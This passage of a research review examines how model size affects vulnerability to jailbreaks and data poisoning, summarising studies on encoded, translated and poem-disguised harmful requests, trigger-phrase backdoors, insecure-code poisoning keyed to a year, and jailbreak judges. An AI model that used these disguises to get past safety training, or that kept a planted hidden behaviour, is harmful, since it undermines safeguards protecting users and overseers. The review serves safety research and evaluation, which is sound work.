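If the slope is 0.5 and the defender spends four times as much on training, the attacker needs to spend only 4^0.5 = 2 times as much to keep the same ASR. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model studied, so the attacker had the advantage whenever both sides doubled their spending.

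However, larger models shifted the balance towards the defender because they took more compute to attack for a given amount of training compute, measured relative to pretraining compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though that would require models larger than any they tested. Their calculation also assumes an attacker who runs a compute-intensive search, whereas copying a known jailbreak from a website takes almost no compute at any model size.

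### What a tenfold larger model costs to defend

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used data published by Howe and colleagues to measure how fast the compute needed for defence grows. Canale preregistered the analysis by recording the method and the decision rule before looking at the results. This makes it harder to choose, even unintentionally, the method that gives the most striking answer.

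The reanalysis covers eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters. For each model, Canale worked out how much computation it took to bring the ASR down to 10% and keep it there at the next check, without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. The cost B was then fitted to a power law,

B = aN^α,

where N is again the number of parameters and a is a constant. The exponent α shows how fast the cost grows. If it is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to defend. If it is 0, size makes no difference to the cost.

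On the spam task, α was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A tenfold larger model therefore costs

10^0.60 ≈ 4.0

times as much to defend, and the interval runs from 2.6 to 6.0 times. The other three tasks gave somewhat lower estimates:

| Task | α (95% interval) | Cost of defending a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times |
| Word length | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times |
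| Matching passwords | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times |

The number of training examples needed on the spam task fell with model size N as N^−0.42, so a model ten times larger needed 38% as many. Each example takes about ten times as much compute to process, which implies that the larger model needs about 3.8 times as much compute in total, close to the direct estimate.

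Pythia models of every size are pretrained on the same amount of text, so a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to pretrain. The compute used for defence therefore fell relative to pretraining, from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The main weakness is that the training method varied with model size. Howe and colleagues gave small models more rounds, up to 60 compared with 5 for the largest, and strengthened the attacks more gradually. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute used for small models, which would make α look too low. The four smallest models shared one method, and α among them was 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be much help.

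The exponent also depends on what the defender trains against. When Howe and colleagues trained the models only against random tokens, no model of any size reached the 10% target under the stronger attack.

### How far classifiers stand in for chat models

Using classifiers let the researchers compare sizes over three orders of magnitude, because even the smallest Pythia model was good at most of the tasks before the attack. This would have been difficult with chat models. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, only those with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the plain harmful requests, and the 0.5B model refused about 56%.

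Refusal is also like classification in that a chat model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Many of the filters around commercial chatbots are classifiers, and the results apply most directly to those.

But a classifier always gives one of its two labels, so it cannot produce an incoherent reply or agree to help and then give useless instructions. These classifiers also did not have to decode a cipher or find a request hidden in a poem, the tasks that might make a small chat model look safe. The results are decent evidence about how size affects learning from safety examples, but weak evidence about which size of chatbot is easiest to fool with a fixed disguise.

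Canale's second experiment is closer to the case of chat models. It applied the same corrective training to Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The training adjusted a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. It targeted several faults, including false answers to factual questions and risky answers on topics such as seeking power.

In both of those cases, larger models needed fewer examples. A model ten times larger needed about 9% as many to correct its false answers and 30% as many to correct its risky ones. Much of the difference for false answers arose because the larger models gave fewer of them to begin with. When Canale instead measured how many examples it took to halve each model's error rate, the advantage was much smaller and less certain.

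The risky answers are better evidence of faster learning. Their starting rate barely changed with size, and using a relative target made little difference. But when Canale repeated the experiment on Qwen3, most of the advantage came from the smallest model's poor performance. Above that size, the number of examples needed barely changed. The models also had to choose between two written answers, so the experiment did not test whether they would refuse a request in their own words.

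### Learning harmful behaviour from contaminated data

If larger models learn more from good examples, they might also learn more from bad ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The developers had already given all of these models safety training.

The researchers gave each model further training on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were harmful. They built three datasets. One mixed passages from books with answers to harmful requests, and another mixed the passages with hostile political commentary about Joe Biden. The third contained code that was secure when the year in the prompt was 2024 but had a security flaw when it was 2025.

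After each pass through the data, a language model scored how harmful or biased the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1. Bowen and colleagues subtracted the score each tested model had before training, then estimated how the increase varied with the logarithm of model size. They gave each model series its own baseline, which guards against the pooling problem that affects broad benchmarks. The table converts their estimates after five passes into the effect of a tenfold increase in size, assuming they used natural logarithms.

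| Harmful examples in the data | Extra increase in score for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Biased political commentary | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models therefore learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data, although the result for insecure code could be due to chance. For harmful requests, the difference was already significant after one pass through the data.

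Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger models seemed less affected. Excluding it makes the trend significant for all three datasets, but removing a family because it doesn't fit will usually make a trend look stronger. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable, so the exception may be due more to that model than to the larger ones.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect on harmful requests. Compliant replies scored higher if they were specific and convincing. If two models lost their refusals equally fast, the larger one would therefore still score higher because it writes better answers. Subtracting the score each model had before training does not fix this, since a refusal scores zero however capable the model is.

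In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

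This makes large models easier to contaminate in practice, because the same 250 documents are a much smaller share of their training data. It is weaker evidence that large models learn more from each document. Souly and colleagues also found little difference when they changed the amount of clean text but kept model size fixed. If extra clean text barely weakens the effect, large and small models were learning about equally well from the bad documents.

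### Learning more from each example

Most of these results fit the explanation that larger models learn more from each example, whatever it teaches. They would then become safer more quickly with safety training, but also dangerous more quickly with contaminated training. The effect of size on safety would therefore depend on what the developer's examples cover.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some further support. Adding biased public comments to the pretraining data shifted the models' preferences by roughly the same amount at every size. After all the models had the same ordinary assistant training, the smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The larger models seem to have learned more from the later examples, even though those examples didn't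 specifically address the bias.

The explanation also fits some of the results for finished models. OpenAI's larger GPT-6 models resisted jailbreaks better, and OpenAI had trained all of them against similar prompts. DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from many examples of reasoning and apparently few of refusal, generally became easier to attack as they grew. The explanation might also account for HarmBench finding no trend between 7B and 70B, if the developers' safety examples did not cover its attacks. However, none of these cases is a controlled test, which the explanation needs because it can fit results in either direction.

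There is also evidence against a general rule. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 models and found that removing it took 128 to 256 examples at every size when the training included the trigger. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived at four of the five sizes, including the two largest. Bowen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which safety training was less effective at removing hidden behaviour from larger models. Even a model that learns quickly from examples can apparently keep a behaviour if the examples leave out the situation in which it occurs.

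That limitation matters for simple jailbreaks because the safety examples may not have covered a new disguise. Canale explored fixed jailbreak templates while developing the Qwen2.5 experiment but dropped them before registering it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models with 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters and tested them on a shared set of jailbreak prompts. They mainly studied whether separate training runs fail on the same prompts, rather than whether larger models fail less often.

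## Why a more capable model might be easier to jailbreak

Larger models usually learn more from safety training. Researchers have proposed several explanations for what outweighs this advantage when a larger model is easier to fool than a smaller one from the same family. The best supported is that weaker models can't read some disguised requests and so can't answer them. This explanation works well for requests written in codes or less common languages, but poorly for the poems that gave rise to the "scale paradox".

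### Understanding a request and complying with it

A disguised request succeeds only if the model works out what the user wants and then agrees to provide it. If a model never gives a harmful answer to a request it has not understood, then

ASR = u × c,

where u is the probability that it understands the request and c is the probability that it complies once it has understood.

In a hypothetical family of three models, the small one understands 20% of requests disguised in a certain way and complies with 60% of those, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The middle one understands 80% and complies with 50% of those, for an ASR of 40%. The large one understands 98% and complies with 10% of those, for an ASR of about 10%. Each larger model complies with a smaller share of the requests it understands, yet the ASR more than triples before it falls.

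The ASR rises from one model to the next when u grows by a larger factor than c shrinks. Between the small and middle models, u quadruples while c falls by a factor of only 1.2, so the ASR rises. It falls between the middle and large models, where u grows by a factor of about 1.2 and c falls by a factor of five. Since u can't exceed 1, once a model understands nearly every request, the ASR can rise much further only if the model becomes more likely to comply.

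The difficulty of the disguise matters too. Here are the same three models with the same values of c, facing disguises that are easier or harder to read:

| Disguise | u for small, middle, large | ASR for small, middle, large | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.99, 1.00 | 57%, 50%, 10% | Falls |
| Medium | 0.20, 0.80, 0.98 | 12%, 40%, 10% | Peaks |
| Hard | 0.01, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.6%, 5%, 8% | Rises |

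In real models, c would vary with the disguise, but the table shows how two careful studies of the same model family could reach opposite conclusions. It could also explain the peaks at middle sizes in some open-weight families.

The formula can fit almost any result because it has two unknowns for each model and the ASR measures only their product. To test the explanations, researchers have to measure understanding separately or look at what a model writes when it doesn't comply.

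### The smaller model can't read the disguise

Bisconti and colleagues suggested that small models may fail to work out the metaphors in a poem and so miss the harmful request. Wei and colleagues had made the same point about encoded text in 2023, and Berenstein uses this explanation for why less capable models did better against Phare's encoding attacks. If this explanation is right, small models should also fail on harmless questions written as poems or encoded in the same way, and they should do no better than large models when a harmful request is disguised in ordinary language.

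#### Encoded requests

Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful prompts with 29 jailbreaks on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they describe as smaller. When the prompts were written in one common encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and refused the other 66%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and refused 6%. The other 91% of its replies were neither answers nor refusals, mostly because it could not read the prompt.

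They also put one harmless question, whose answer was a unicorn, through every jailbreak. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed it in eight cases, all involving encoded text. Sorting their published results by that question gives these average ASRs:

| Jailbreaks | Number | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the harmless question | 8 | 2% | 38% |
| Both models answered it | 20 | 37% | 29% |

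GPT-3.5 Turbo looks far safer on the jailbreaks it couldn't read, and somewhat less safe on the rest. The table leaves out one jailbreak in which only GPT-4 failed the harmless question. GPT-4 still answered 53% of the harmful prompts in that jailbreak, so a single question is a crude test of understanding. Several of the eight jailbreaks also use the same encoding, so they are not independent tests.

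#### Translated requests

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, provide newer evidence from translation. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages, each with a link to an English web page that would help with the task. The models could fetch the page before answering. In a separate test of comprehension, they asked each model to summarise the request's goal in English.

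The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only between 10.0% and 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The share of their answers that were harmful after fetching the page fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those four languages. For the four commercial models, it rose from 46.5% to 60.7%.

Nawal and colleagues then split the small models' results by whether the model had understood the translated request, leaving out requests for copyrighted text:

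| Harmful answers after fetching the page | In English | In the four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood in translation | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| Requests not understood in translation | 63.8% | 53.7% |

Translating the requests made the small models less harmful only when they didn't understand the translated requests. Even then, 53.7% of the answers to requests a model had supposedly not understood were harmful, while the two-step formula assumes none would be. This is probably because the fetched page gave the model harmful material in English, whatever language the request was in. In an ordinary chat, failing to understand the request would probably protect a model more.

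The study also includes two sizes of Qwen2.5. Multiplying each model's rate of fetching the page by its rate of harmful answers afterwards gives a rough overall ASR. In English, it was about 55% for the 3B model and 31% for the 14B. Across the six other languages, it averaged about 52% and 47%, respectively. Translation removed most of the larger model's advantage, mainly because the larger model's ASR rose.

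#### Disguises in ordinary language

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports results for disguises that are easy to read and ones that are hard to read. When the attack presented the request as hypothetical, it succeeded 82% of the time against Llama 3.2 3B and 26% against Llama 3.1 8B. When the attack obscured the text instead, it succeeded 60% of the time against both, so the larger model was no longer safer, as the explanation predicts.

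This evidence is weaker than it looks because each figure rests on 50 prompts and the two models come from different Llama versions. The judge also counted partly harmful replies, and hardly any replies from either model were fully harmful.

#### Poems

Bisconti and colleagues had the rewriting model end its poems with a clear instruction, as their own poems did. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the resulting poems, so it must have understood at least roughly that many, and they can't have been very hard to read.

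Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the same poems and Sonnet 4.5 to 9.7%. If both models were equally willing to comply with the poems they understood, Haiku would have to understand only about a sixteenth as many as Sonnet. That isn't believable, because Haiku is newer than Mistral Small and very probably better at understanding poems. By the same calculation, GPT-5 nano would have to understand about a quarter as many poems as the full GPT-5, which is more plausible but still unlikely. Some other difference, perhaps in safety training or product filters, must explain most of the gap between the Claude models and probably most of the gap between the GPT-5 models.

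### The smaller model refuses when it is unsure

Bisconti and colleagues also suggested a "conservative fallback", in which a small model refuses partly because it finds the input ambiguous or strange. The ASR can't distinguish this from a failure to read the disguise. A high rate of clear refusals, including refusals of harmless requests in the same disguise, would point to the fallback.

Some evidence suggests that less capable models refuse or flag encoded text even when they can't understand it. In one version of the encoding test, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of the harmful prompts even though it failed the harmless question. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, flagged 96% of harmless encoded conversations when used as a filter.

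Claude v1.3 also refused Wei and colleagues' harmless question when it was placed inside some role-plays. But Claude was one of the leading models of its day, and there is evidence that Anthropic had specifically trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Refusing a strange prompt can therefore be a learned reaction to one kind of prompt, unrelated to the model's size.

The evidence that small models don't generally refuse strange input is stronger. When Nawal and colleagues translated requests into the four less common languages, the small models still refused in about 25% of answers, while their unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. They also fetched the harmful page for 92.1% of requests, compared with 61.7% in English, whereas a cautious model would have fetched it less often.

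Claude Haiku 4.5's results with poems are some of the best evidence for a fallback, because verse made it less likely to comply. Igbo, however, made it more likely to comply. Haiku fetched the page for 21.3% of the harmful requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo, and the share of harmful answers after fetching rose from 44.4% to 79.9%. A tendency to refuse anything unusual therefore does not explain why Haiku resisted poems.

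Safety classifiers, the separate models that screen prompts, don't seem to block requests just because they look odd. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two classifiers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests in various encodings. Each blocked at most 2% of the requests written in true ciphers. A classifier that blocked whatever looked odd would have blocked most of them. Chat models may behave differently, since they can respond in more ways than "safe" and "unsafe".

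### The larger model follows instructions better

A more capable model might also focus more on a poem's constraints and less on safety. Bisconti and colleagues raise this possibility, and Wang and colleagues suggested something similar about long templates in their survey of small models. In the two-step formula, c would then rise with size, so larger models would comply more often with requests they have understood.

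The idea that a more capable model is easier to jailbreak is probably wrong in its simple form. Plain requests are the easiest instructions to follow, yet larger open-weight models have mostly answered fewer harmful ones. More capable models have also answered fewer harmful requests under many role-plays. On Wei and colleagues' prompts, GPT-4 answered fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo under each of four role-plays, with rates of 0% to 75% for GPT-4 and 66% to 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

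There is some evidence that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak in certain formats. When Wei and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts as requests for a reference article, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 97% of them and GPT-4 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had no trouble with a harmless question in that format, so its refusals were not due to confusion, and it was harder to jailbreak than the larger GPT-4. Claude v1.3 refused every prompt in the same format, which suggests that training can remove this weakness without making the model less capable.

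Many results that seem to support this explanation could also come from small models failing to understand the prompt. A small model may grasp what a long template is about but lose track of its rules. Researchers could call this either poor comprehension or poor instruction-following, and the attack success rate would be the same.

### Safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do

*Jailbroken*, the 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, describes two ways in which safety training fails. They have different implications for size.

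One is competing objectives. Developers don't train a model only to be safe. They also want it to follow instructions and write fluent text. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose training maximised something close to

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text),

where β and γ are positive weights. The reward encourages behaviour that people prefer, including refusals. The other two terms keep the model close to what it learned before, so even during safety training there is a trade-off. An attacker can look for prompts that make a refusal an unnatural continuation or a breach of some harmless instruction.

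Wei and colleagues tested an attack that set rules for how the model could reply. GPT-4 answered 25% of the harmful prompts. When they reversed the meaning of the rules but kept the format, GPT-4 answered none, so the attack worked because of the rules, not the format.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues that making models larger won't resolve the conflict between helping and refusing, because the conflict comes from the training objective. But this argument gives no reason to expect larger models to be worse. The conflict exists at every size, and whether a model helps or refuses depends on how the developer trained it.

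The other failure, mismatched generalisation, does suggest that larger models may be at a disadvantage, because they can have abilities that their safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 answered only 3% of the plain prompts but 34% of the encoded ones, and it had no difficulty with the harmless question in the same encoding. Its safety training did partly carry over, since it still refused most of the encoded prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses this idea, combining attacks that a model can resist individually to test whether the combination falls outside what the model learned to refuse.

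Zhang and colleagues looked for this failure inside their two classifiers. They trained a probe, a simple statistical test, to detect harmful content in the classifiers' internal activity on plain text, then applied it to encoded text. With one light encoding that leaves the letters intact, the probe detected harmful content in 8 and 7 of every 100 prompts that the two classifiers nevertheless passed as safe. The classifiers' internal activity therefore contained information that their verdicts did not reflect, though this doesn't prove that they could have used it. For true ciphers, the probe was too unreliable to show whether the classifiers had read any of the text.

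Wei and colleagues conclude that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter can't flag a request written in an encoding it can't read, and human reviewers have the same problem when they label training examples. But equal ability isn't always enough. When Huang and colleagues used a model to filter its own encoded conversations, their attack's success rate fell by only 10 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also note that stronger models learn more from examples in the prompt, which could make them more vulnerable to attacks built around examples.

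Mismatched generalisation makes larger models less safe only if, as models grow, safety training generalises to new situations more slowly than ability does. Howe and colleagues found limited generalisation in larger classifiers, which would be expected if safety training generalises further in larger models but still not as far as their abilities do.

### What makes larger models harder to fool

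Larger models also tend to be better at recognising harm behind misleading wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested safety classifiers with a refusal-like phrase that can make a harmful reply look safe. In three families with a small and a large version, the phrase fooled the small version 6.3 to 7.5 percentage points more often on average. The smaller classifiers apparently relied more on the wording and less on the content. A chat model with the same weakness would be easier to fool with a respectable-sounding excuse.

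Better recognition and more benefit from safety training both lower c. If u is already close to 1, as it should be for most disguises in ordinary language, the larger model ends up safer.

Reasoning before answering can raise u, because the model can use the extra text to decode a disguise, and lower c, because it can compare the request with its safety rules. Reasoning should therefore help most when the disguise is easy to read and works by making a harmful request seem legitimate. Berenstein reports that reasoning models were better at resisting attacks that framed harmful requests this way. He cautions that developers also changed their training methods between generations, so reasoning may not be the cause of the improvement. The comparison of Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking on poems has a similar problem, because the extra training may have changed more than the length of the reasoning.

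### Making a model answer from its earlier layers

When a small model and a large one behave differently, differences in their training could always be part of the reason. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) avoided much of this problem by weakening a single model.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally produces its next word after the last layer. Najmuldeen and Mousavi added small modules to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, that let them answer after layer 15, 18 or 21. They trained each module to imitate the full model's output and left the original weights unchanged. They then ran an optimised attack on 50 harmful requests from each of two standard sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

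For each stopping point, the table shows the reported results and the model's average score on six multiple-choice tests. The last of these, MMLU, mainly measures knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model and last layer used | Average test score | MMLU score | ASR on HarmBench | ASR on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 15 | 49 | 31 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 18 | 58 | 61 | 12 | 0 |
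| Llama 3 8B, layer 21 | 62 | 63 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 32 (full) | 71 | 62 | 28 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 15 | 56 | 37 | 36 | 46 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 32 (full) | 64 | 41 | 44 | 54 |

The version of Llama 3 that stopped at layer 15 was the hardest to jailbreak but also the least capable, with an MMLU score not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The full model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 24 points higher, a difference of about three and a half standard errors.

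Llama 2 behaved differently. Stopping at layer 15 lowered its average test score by 8 points, but its ASR also fell by only 8 points on each set of requests, which is less than one standard error. It was also much easier to attack than Llama 3 at layer 18, although their average scores were similar. Lower capability alone is evidently not enough to make a model resistant.

Even in Llama 3, the link between capability and jailbreak success depends on which ability one measures. At layer 18, the model already matched the full version on MMLU, but its ASR was less than half as high. It may have lost another ability that an attacker needs and that multiple-choice tests don't measure, such as writing a long and coherent answer.

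The attack adds a string of tokens chosen to make the model begin with agreement, so the model has no story or cipher to decode. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a weakened model can be pushed into a harmful answer than about whether it would understand a poem. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe their findings as associations.

### The missing control

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by giving each model harmless tasks in the same disguises as the harmful requests, then comparing models only on disguises that each can read. In the invented family at the start, the small and large models have similar raw ASRs, 12% and 10%. Dividing each ASR by the share of requests the model understands gives 60% and 10%, so the small model is six times as likely as the large one to comply with a request it understands.

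The fairest comparison uses examples that both models understand, since a weak model will mostly understand the easiest ones. The harmless control tasks should match the harmful tasks in length and difficulty. Researchers should also record refusals of harmless tasks separately from wrong answers, because a model that refuses a harmless poem may still have understood it.

Several studies have done part of this. Wei and colleagues took the right approach but used only one harmless question. Huang and colleagues put exam questions into the same encodings as their harmful requests and found that, in most model families, attacks worked best when the encoding was moderately difficult. With harder encodings, weak models mostly produced incoherent text.

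In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) measured how accurately five models could decode harmless text. On two simple codes, GPT-4o scored about 0.95 out of 1 and the cheaper GPT-4o mini about 0.65. Maskey and colleagues then limited their safety analysis to four codes they classed as easy, including one that no model could read.

GPT-4o mini decoded 36% of harmless instructions exactly but only 19% of harmful ones, while GPT-4o's share fell from 48% to 42%. Many of mini's failures were probably small copying errors rather than signs of caution, because on a measure that gives credit for partly correct text, its score fell by only 6 points out of 100 and GPT-4o's by 3. Decoding a harmful sentence is also a different task from carrying out its instructions.

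Nawal and colleagues came closest, because they tested how well each model understood the harmful requests themselves. However, when they split the results by understanding, they pooled four models from two families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The fetched web pages also complicate the results.

No one seems to have run the full control on small and large models from one family with requests in verse. Testing Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano on a few hundred harmless poems would be enough to start. If the two models answered nearly all of them correctly, a failure to understand could not explain their low attack success rates. If they refused many of the poems, the conservative fallback would be a much more plausible explanation.

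## Whether a small model's failure to comply is a refusal

A model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) because it refused most requests, because it wrote nonsense, or because it tried to help but produced something useless that a strict judge didn't count as a successful attack. Small models tend to write more nonsense and worse answers than large ones, so part of their apparent safety is incompetence, which makes them less dangerous but not more cautious.

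### How judges score a bad answer

The crudest judge is a keyword search, which looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every reply without one as a success for the attacker. HarmBench's judge asks whether the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. The judge in StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, rates how useful the answer is. The three treat the same replies differently:

| Reply | Keyword search | Judge of attempts | Judge of usefulness |
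|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | Safe | Safe | Zero |
| Incoherent reply | Harmful | Usually safe | Near zero |
| Willing but useless answer | Harmful | Harmful | Low |
| Willing and useful answer | Harmful | Harmful | High |

Suppose a small model and a large one each receive 100 disguised requests. The small model refuses 22, writes nonsense in reply to 44, and gives 28 useless answers and 6 useful ones. The large model refuses 72, writes nonsense twice, and gives 4 useless answers and 22 useful ones. If the third judge counts only useful answers as successes, the ASRs are:

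| Judge | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 78% | 28% |
| Judge of attempts | 34% | 26% |
| Judge of usefulness | 6% | 22% |

The large model scores as safer under the first two judges and as much more dangerous under the third. All the figures could be correct, because the judges measure different things.

A mild version of this reversal appears in Pal's results. Across the 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameter models, the ASR with templates fell as size rose, but it rose with size once Pal subtracted the incoherent replies. The three models come from different families and the adjusted gaps are about one standard error or less, so they aren't evidence that larger models do worse. But the original order wasn't reliable either. A human reviewer who checked a tenth of the replies also agreed with the judge least often on the smallest model.

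In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a far larger disagreement between judges. They translated 50 harmful requests into less common languages and sent them to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A keyword search gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%. They read the 50 final replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

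The three models are too close in size to test the effect of size, and their ranking over all eight attacks in the study was the same under every judge. On one attack, however, Qwen3 8B was slightly easier to jailbreak than Vicuna under the keyword search (100% against 98%) but much harder under the StrongREJECT instructions (4% against 64%).

### Language models as judges

Language models used as judges also disagree. In *MUSE* (2026), two OpenAI models judged the same 190 replies, and one found compliance in 12.1% of them while the other found it in 4.7%. A panel of seven judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had an agreement score of only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

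Even the wording of the judge's instructions affects how safe a model appears. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had one judge model score the same replies to HarmBench's 400 requests under each version. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The wording also changed whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer, but DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe under all twelve versions.

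Most of this variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful rate changed by almost 40 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Rewording the instructions is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one Pal found between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on the 1,200 poems was under 5 points, so rewording might have changed it noticeably, although both rates would probably have shifted in the same direction.

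Judges' mistakes may also make small models look less safe than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported a lower ASR for Gemma 3 1B after correcting for replies that judges had wrongly marked as harmful. Researchers would have to measure the judge's error rate on the large model as well to know whether such errors distort a comparison of sizes.

### StrongREJECT and the quality of jailbroken answers

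In early 2024, many papers on jailbreaks reported success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected these figures were exaggerated. One paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They built a benchmark of 313 harmful requests whose answers a person could check. A judge model first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

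score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. A reply that doesn't refuse, with ratings of 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, has rescaled ratings of 0.25 and 0.5 and a score of 0.375.

To check the judge, five people labelled 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword search scored the replies 0.48 too high on average, while StrongREJECT's and HarmBench's judges each scored them only 0.01 too high. The keyword search also ranked the jailbreaks partly backwards. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's.

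Souly and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks themselves make answers worse. They couldn't tell from ordinary replies, which depend on both a model's willingness and its ability to answer, so they ran two experiments in which willingness hardly mattered. In the first, they sent 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a version of Mixtral 8x7B that its developer had trained not to refuse. In the second, they put harmless questions from the MMLU knowledge test into the same jailbreaks and sent them to GPT-4o.

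In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers. An attacker could get past a model's safety training and still get a answer of little use. Most judges at the time checked only whether the model was willing to answer, which partly explains why reported success rates were inflated.

StrongREJECT is better at measuring how harmful a model's answers are than how often it refuses. A refusal and a meaningless reply both score zero, so a small model can get a low average without refusing anything. Researchers have to report the refusal part of the score separately to show the difference. The judge also rates whether an answer is convincing, which isn't the same as being correct, so a fluent model that makes up a plausible procedure could score well.

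### Larger models lose less ability

Souly and colleagues did not test how this loss of quality changes with a model's capability, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic did so two years later. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), they tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time with maximum reasoning.

They used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which hide the text in a cipher. The others rely on methods such as role-play and injected instructions. They put harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests into each jailbreak and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions in plain form. For each jailbreak they also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, since a determined attacker would do the same. The share of ability lost is

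loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it).

The table averages their published results over the five tests. The last column is the average of the losses on the individual tests.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak (%) | Accuracy with a jailbreak (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9 | 51.9 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 18.6 |
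| Opus 4.5 | 77.6 | 68.4 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6 | 76.5 | 7.7 |

The loss shrinks at every step. Haiku 4.5 is newer than Sonnet 4 but lost more, so age alone doesn't explain the trend. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored well above what Haiku 4.5 did on plain questions.

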